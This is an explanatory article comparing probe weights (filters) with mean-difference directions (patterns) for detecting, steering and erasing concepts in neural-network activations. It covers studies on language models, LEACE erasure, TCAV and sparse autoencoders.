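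Clark and colleagues report significant improvements on XAI-TRIS over popular explanation methods and over reading the curves directly. They also studied COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, and the hospital records in MIMIC-IV. In a model that predicted deaths in hospital, they found all three kinds of disagreement that linear models can show. One feature had a strong curve but no relation to mortality, another was somewhat informative but had a curve in the opposite direction, and a third predicted mortality by itself although the model made little use of it. These examples illustrate the problem, but they can't show whether the correction works because nobody knows the correct importance of the features.

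### Whitening and watermarks

Haufe co-authored PatternLocal, PatternGAM and the benchmark on which both did well. The 2026 follow-up studies described here also come from his collaborators. Tests by independent researchers on their own benchmark would be stronger evidence.

One of these studies, *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, examines a different remedy called whitening, which removes the correlations between features before training. Some whitening transformations keep a one-to-one match between old and new features, so the analyst can still draw the explanation on the original image. The study tests whether explanations of models trained on whitened images highlight fewer suppressors.

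A calculation for the heartbeat example suggests that whitening helps only partly. Symmetric whitening multiplies the features by the inverse square root of their covariance matrix, so the model needs the weights Cov(x)^½w to make the same predictions as before. The Haufe transform uses Cov(x)w, which applies the full covariance matrix rather than its square root. With original weights of 1 and −1, the whitened weights are proportional to (3, −2), so the suppressor still gets two thirds as much weight as the informative electrode.

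The other study raises a difficulty that removing suppressors may not solve. In *Feature salience*, Clark and colleagues trained networks to tell dogs from cats. According to their talk, watermarks appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one training set, on half of each in another, and on none in a third. When the test images had watermarks, explanation methods highlighted them for all three networks, including the one that had never seen a watermark in training. A highlighted watermark is therefore not enough to show that a network has learned to use it as a shortcut. An analyst can check this more directly by adding watermarks to test images and measuring whether the network's output shifts towards "dog".

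## Choosing between probe weights and mean differences inside neural networks

A neural network converts each input into lists of numbers called activations. In a language model, each layer computes one list per token (a word or part of a word), usually several thousand numbers long. Many concepts, such as whether a statement is true, seem to correspond roughly to directions in the space of activations. Researchers use these directions to detect a concept, to erase it from the activations, and to steer a model by adding the direction to its activations while it generates text.

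A direction for a concept usually comes from either a probe or a mean difference. A probe is a linear model trained to predict from the activations whether the concept is present, and its weights form the direction. The mean difference is the average activation with the concept present minus the average with it absent. If each coordinate counts as a feature, the probe's weights are a filter and the mean difference is its pattern. For a linear discriminant without regularisation, the Haufe transform converts the weights exactly into the mean difference, up to scale.

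The heartbeat example also applies here. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, x1 = s + d and x2 = d, where s is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and d is a signal for the statement's length, with variance 4. True and false statements are equally common. The best probe has weights (1, −1) and recovers s exactly. The average activation is (1, 0) for true statements and (−1, 0) for false ones, so the mean difference is (2, 0).

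### Detecting a concept

The probe is better for detection because it cancels whatever obscures the concept. In the example, using the mean difference as a detector means judging truth by x1 = s + d alone. If d is Gaussian, this classifies 69% of statements correctly, while the probe classifies all of them correctly.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, measured the gap in real models. They built a family of directions that runs from a filter to the mean difference:

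w(λ) ∝ (C + λI)⁻¹Δ,

where C is again the within-class covariance and Δ the mean difference. A small λ makes the direction adjust strongly for the covariance, as a discriminant does. As λ grows, the direction approaches Δ. They had fewer examples than coordinates, so C had no inverse and λ had to be above zero. They measured λ in units of τ, the average variance of a coordinate within a class.

Tests covered truthfulness and sentiment in three models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. Detection worked best near λ = τ in all six combinations of model and concept, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on held-out texts. The mean difference reached only 0.60 to 0.89.

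### How far apart the two directions are

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas compared the weights, patterns and mean differences of 150 probes. They first had language models reason step by step and saved the activations. They then copied each activation into a run in which the model had to answer immediately, and labelled it "recovering" if the answer was correct and "failed" if it wasn't. The probes predicted this label from the activation. There was one for each of 25 reasoning tasks at three layers of two models. The table gives median cosine similarities:

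| Directions compared | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern and mean difference | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Weights and pattern | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Weights, least similar pair of five refits | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Pattern, least similar pair of five refits | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A cosine of 0.30 means an angle of about 73 degrees, so the weights pointed in a very different direction from the pattern. The pattern nearly matched the mean difference, even though the probes were logistic regressions with a ridge penalty. A researcher who has labels can therefore usually approximate the pattern by subtracting one class average from the other.

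Overlapping training data probably inflates the figures for refits, as with cross-validation folds in the brain studies. But the overlap was the same for weights and patterns, so the comparison between them is fair.

A stable direction may not be useful for control. Mehrafarin and Konstas also steered the models with a separate direction for each question, which they computed by subtracting half the average failed activation from the average recovering one. This raised the accuracy of Llama's immediate answers from 46% to 85%, but building the directions required knowing the correct answers. When they averaged the directions over all questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46%.

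### Steering with a direction

The forward model gives a reason to expect the mean difference to steer better. In the example, changing the truth signal moves the activation along (1, 0), and changing the length signal moves it along (1, 1). Adding the probe's weights is therefore the same as adding two units of truth and removing one unit of length:

(1, −1) = 2 × (1, 0) − 1 × (1, 1).

The probe's output rises, but the later layers also receive an activation that corresponds to a shorter statement. Adding (1, 0) instead changes only the truth signal.

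A fair test has to control for steering strength, since a strong enough push along almost any direction will disrupt the output. Sadeghi and Becker did this by holding side effects fixed. They ran 200 neutral sentences through each model with and without steering and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They then compared the directions, each at the strength that produced the same small change.

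For truthfulness, they measured how much steering raised the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, they measured the change in the odds of positive words over negative ones after the start of a review. The table gives the effects relative to that of the mean difference, which is 1:

| Concept and model | λ = τ | λ = 10τ | λ = 100τ |
|---|---|---|---|
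| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 | 1.21 | 1.29 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.51 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.16 |

Steering worked best at values of λ between 10τ and 316τ, and these were always closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, which gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best range for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best range for detection was, though the two ranges overlapped in four of those 59.

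This result doesn't show that the mean difference is the best steering direction. When Sadeghi and Becker chose an intermediate direction on one set of reviews and tested it on another, it steered sentiment 27 to 56% more strongly than the mean difference. Much of this advantage arose because they had computed the directions from up to 120 words of each review but steered on prompts containing only the first 24 words and an unfinished sentence. When they computed the directions from the steering prompts instead, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell to 31% in Qwen.

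Matching the texts did not always help the mean difference. For truthfulness, matching them meant removing an instruction from the steering prompt, which cut the mean difference's effect in Gemma by two thirds. An intermediate direction then steered 87% more strongly. The tests measured likelihoods, not whether the model's answers changed. A sensible approach is to start with the mean difference and try a few intermediate directions on held-out prompts.

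Most of the results can be explained if only the part of a push that lies along the mean difference affects behaviour. The steering effect is then proportional to the push's strength times the cosine of its angle with the mean difference. Directions at the probe end had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46, and the budget allowed pushes along them to be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as those along the mean difference, which was not enough to make up for the smaller cosines. This rule correctly predicted where steering would work best in all six combinations of model and concept. It underestimated the effect of intermediate directions on sentiment in Llama and Qwen, so other parts of those directions must also have influenced the output.

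Filters and patterns also need different treatment when moved between models, just as rescaling a feature has opposite effects on its weight and its pattern entry. To move a steering direction from model A to model B, a researcher multiplies it by the matrix that converts A's activations into B's. A probe's weights must instead be multiplied by the transpose of the matrix that converts B's activations into A's. With matrices fitted on neutral text, transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. Transferred mean differences kept 44 to 93% of the steering effect, a smaller share than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. Sadeghi and Becker caution that some of this loss may come from the fitted matrices.

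### Choosing the contrast

A mean difference describes whatever distinguishes the two sets of examples, which may not be the behaviour the researcher wants to change. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B questions about real entities and invented ones, such as the country "Norlandia". The mean difference between the two sets of questions separated them perfectly, but adding it to the activations made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. The mean difference was also almost at right angles to a refusal direction built from the model's output weights (cosine −0.06).

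Sadeghi and Becker had more success with a direction for "unknown". They contrasted questions where none of a model's six answers was correct with questions where at least one was. The models had declined to answer most of the questions in the first group, so this contrast largely separated declining from answering. Adding the mean difference raised the rate of "I don't know" by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the model had been wrong and inconsistent, but only by 2 to 5 points where it had repeated the same wrong answer.

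The two studies used different models and steering methods, but together they suggest choosing examples that differ in the behaviour itself, not just in the circumstances expected to cause it. The choice between filter and pattern also mattered less with the "unknown" contrast. The probe direction worked about as well as the mean difference in Qwen and Gemma, and worse only in Llama.

Even with a suitable contrast, steering fails for some behaviours. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun tested mean differences on 36 datasets about the behaviour and personality of AI assistants. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences within individual pairs of examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two sets of activations were well separated along the mean difference. A researcher can check both before trying to steer.

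### Erasing a concept

Researchers erase a concept to stop a model from using it, or to see how the model behaves without it. *LEACE* (2023), by Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, shows that no linear predictor of the concept can beat a constant guess, under any convex measure of error, if and only if every class has the same average activation after erasure. Under a convex measure, such as squared error or the loss used in logistic regression, a linear predictor's average error on a class is at least its error at the class's average activation. If all classes share that average, the predictor can't do better than always guessing the output it gives there.

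To erase the linearly readable information, an eraser must therefore reduce the mean difference to zero. Fel and colleagues show which directions can do this. Write t for the concept's label and let the activations x have an average of zero. Consider an eraser that measures an amount with one vector, g, and subtracts that amount along another, p:

x′ = x − p(gᵀx), with gᵀp = 1.

The covariance of the new activations with the label is

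Cov(x′, t) = Cov(x, t) − p(gᵀCov(x, t)).

The last term is a multiple of p, so it can cancel Cov(x, t) only if p points in the same direction as Cov(x, t), which is the direction of the pattern. If it does, the two terms cancel for any g with gᵀp = 1.

The two-coordinate example has covariance (1, 0) with the truth label s. Three erasers give these results:

| Eraser | New activation | Covariance with s | Average squared change |
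|---|---|---|---|
| Project out the filter, (1, −1) | (0.5s + d, 0.5s + d) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Project out the pattern, (1, 0) | (0, d) | (0, 0) | 5 |
| LEACE | (d, d) | (0, 0) | 1 |

Projecting out the filter disables the original probe, but a newly trained probe can still explain about 6% of the variance of s. Projecting out the pattern removes all the linearly readable information about s, but it also removes the length signal from the first coordinate.

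LEACE measures the concept with the filter and subtracts that amount along the pattern. In the example, it computes x1 − x2 = s and subtracts s × (1, 0), which leaves the length signal, the noise term ε of the forward model, intact in both coordinates. Belrose and colleagues prove that among erasers that apply a matrix and add a constant, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change that satisfies the condition. Earlier researchers had assumed that an eraser should use an orthogonal projection, which measures and subtracts along the same direction.

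*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative, as measured by AUROC, when the averages with and without the concept are equal. Suppose that after erasure some coordinate is always 0 without the concept, but with it is 1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the other 10%. Both averages are 0, but a rule that predicts the concept whenever the coordinate exceeds 0.5 is right 95% of the time if the classes are balanced. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the number of wrong classifications is not a convex measure of error.

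The theorem also doesn't cover nonlinear predictors, which include the rest of the network. Belrose and colleagues address this by erasing the concept at each layer in turn, which they call concept scrubbing. They justify the linear approach by citing evidence that networks encode features in linear subspaces.

Erasing a concept can also damage a task whose label is correlated with it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes an alternative, SPLINCE, that keeps the covariance between the activations and the task label. In the formula above, p must be the concept's pattern, but the researcher can keep this covariance by choosing a g whose dot product with the task's pattern is zero. This works unless the two patterns point in the same direction.

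### Leaving the concept in but ignoring it

Sometimes a concept should remain in the activations without affecting a later computation. Suppose that computation outputs wᵀx + b, where x is the activation vector. If the concept changes by δ, x moves by δ times the pattern p, and the output changes by δwᵀp. The output is therefore independent of the concept only if wᵀp = 0.

Making w perpendicular to the filter does not remove the output's dependence on s. In the example, the output x1 + x2 = s + 2d has weights (1, 1), which are perpendicular to the filter (1, −1), but it still rises with s.

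Fel and colleagues tested the difference on Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs in which a classifier can learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. They trained classifiers with a penalty on using the background, and varied the direction along which they applied the penalty. They took these directions from continuum regression, which Stone and Brooks introduced in 1990. It finds the direction that maximises

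R² × V^γ,

where R² is the squared correlation between the projected data and the label, V is the variance of the projected data, and γ sets how much the variance counts.

The result is the least-squares filter at γ = 0 and the mean difference at γ = 1. For very large γ, it approaches the direction in which the data vary most, regardless of the label. For γ between 0 and 1, setting the derivative to zero gives a direction proportional to (C + λI)⁻¹Δ with λ = γV/(1 − γ). The directions from the filter to the mean difference therefore belong to the family that Sadeghi and Becker used for steering.

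At the filter end, accuracy on the worst-performing group of images was about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one. It rose quickly as γ increased, levelled off between 1 and 2, and then declined. For the nonlinear classifier, γ = 1.5 was about 1.5 percentage points better than the mean difference. Fel and colleagues conclude that the mean difference is one of many directions that work about equally well, and they prefer it for its simple formula. The low accuracy at the filter end fits their explanation that a filter relies on low-variance directions, so penalizing those directions still lets the classifier use the background along higher-variance ones.

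### Concept activation vectors

Researchers who study image networks call this kind of direction a concept activation vector and usually take it from the weights of a linear classifier. TCAV uses the vector to test whether a concept affects a network's output, by multiplying the output's gradient by the vector. The TCAV score is the share of images with the concept for which the result is positive, so a score near 0.5 suggests little influence.

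Using the wrong vector can make a network appear to use a concept it ignores. Suppose the output in the two-coordinate example is x2 = d, which depends only on length. Its gradient is (0, 1). The gradient's dot product with the pattern (1, 0) is 0, which is correct because truth doesn't affect the output, but its dot product with the filter (1, −1) is −1, so truth appears to lower the output.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, recommend using the pattern instead of classifier weights. They regress each activation coordinate on the concept label, which gives the mean difference when the label is binary. They compared the two methods on images to which they could add a concept, such as a timestamp on a photograph of a skin lesion. The change in activation when they added the concept gave them the true direction. In every convolutional layer of the network VGG16,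 the mean difference was closer to this direction, while the classifier weights separated the images better. The first result is unsurprising because a mean difference estimates nearly the same quantity as the true direction.

Their tests of practical uses are more informative. They built artificial bird images in which a single body part identified each species, so a network had to rely on that part. For VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, TCAV gave the most extreme score possible with the mean difference and weaker scores with classifier weights. For ResNet18, all the methods gave the most extreme score.

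Pahde and colleagues also retrained networks with a penalty on using an unwanted concept. In VGG16, the timestamp's share of the importance for the prediction fell from 62% to 26% when the penalty used the mean difference, but only to 54% with the best classifier weights. The results for ResNet18 were mixed. The mean difference raised its accuracy on images with a timestamp from 54% to 73%, compared with at most 60% for classifier weights, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 84% to 76%. In a test on hand X-rays with altered brightness, some classifier weights corrected ResNet18 better than the mean difference.

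Pahde and colleagues still recommend classifier weights for applications that depend on detecting a concept. One example is a concept bottleneck model, which scores an image for each concept in a list and then uses those scores to make its prediction.

### The two halves of a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders find directions without labels. They rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. The encoder computes how active each direction is,

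z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc),

where σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) applies Haufe and colleagues' distinction between filters and patterns to autoencoders. The encoder detects features in the activations, so its weights may partly serve to cancel other signals. The decoder's directions are a more natural representation of what the autoencoder has learned, because the decoder generates the activations from the feature activities z. If z is held fixed, the decoder that minimises the squared reconstruction error is a regression of the activations on all the activities together, which is the Haufe transform for several outputs.

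In the two-coordinate example, the decoder directions for truth and length would be (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the encoder weights would be (1, −1) and (0, 1). These are the same patterns and filters as in the earlier example of independent component analysis. Fel and colleagues note that encoder and decoder directions coincide only if all the learned directions are at right angles to each other. They recommend using the encoder to detect a concept and the decoder to control how a model uses it.

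A decoder direction may not steer well. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes directions that mainly respond to the input from those that affect the output, and proposes a way to find the latter. Jørgensen and Hansen screened directions by their effect on the output and matched them to topic tags on posts from the Stack Exchange forums. With these directions, a sparse autoencoder steered Gemma 2 almost as well as a light form of fine-tuning did on the AxBench steering benchmark. Sparse autoencoders had previously done poorly on this benchmark. Asking for the topic in the prompt still worked better.

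### When the examples differ in a second concept

The main weakness of the mean difference is that it contains every average difference between the two sets of examples, intended or not. Fel and colleagues derive their results by assuming that the concept varies independently of everything else in the data used to estimate its direction.

Suppose that true and false statements have average activations that differ by 2v, and that long and short statements differ by 2u. If 80% of the true examples are long but only 20% of the false ones are, the mean difference is

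2v + (0.8 − 0.2) × 2u = 2v + 1.2u.

Steering with this direction changes length as well as truth. An eraser fitted to these examples would also fail on balanced text, because the mean difference there is 2v and the eraser removes a different direction. A probe's weights are not a safe alternative either, as the earlier example of correlated features showed.

Braun's results suggest that this happens in practice. He computed mean differences for the same behaviours with seven types of prompt. These mean differences pointed in different directions but steered the model about equally well. One plausible explanation is that each contained the behaviour plus something specific to its type of prompt.

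If the researcher knows about the second concept, they can solve the problem by balancing the examples, here by computing one mean difference among long statements and another among short ones, then averaging the two. Length no longer differs within either comparison, so the result is 2v. If all the true examples are long and all the false ones are short, no calculation can separate the two concepts, and the researcher needs new examples. Balancing also can't remove a difference that the researcher hasn't noticed.
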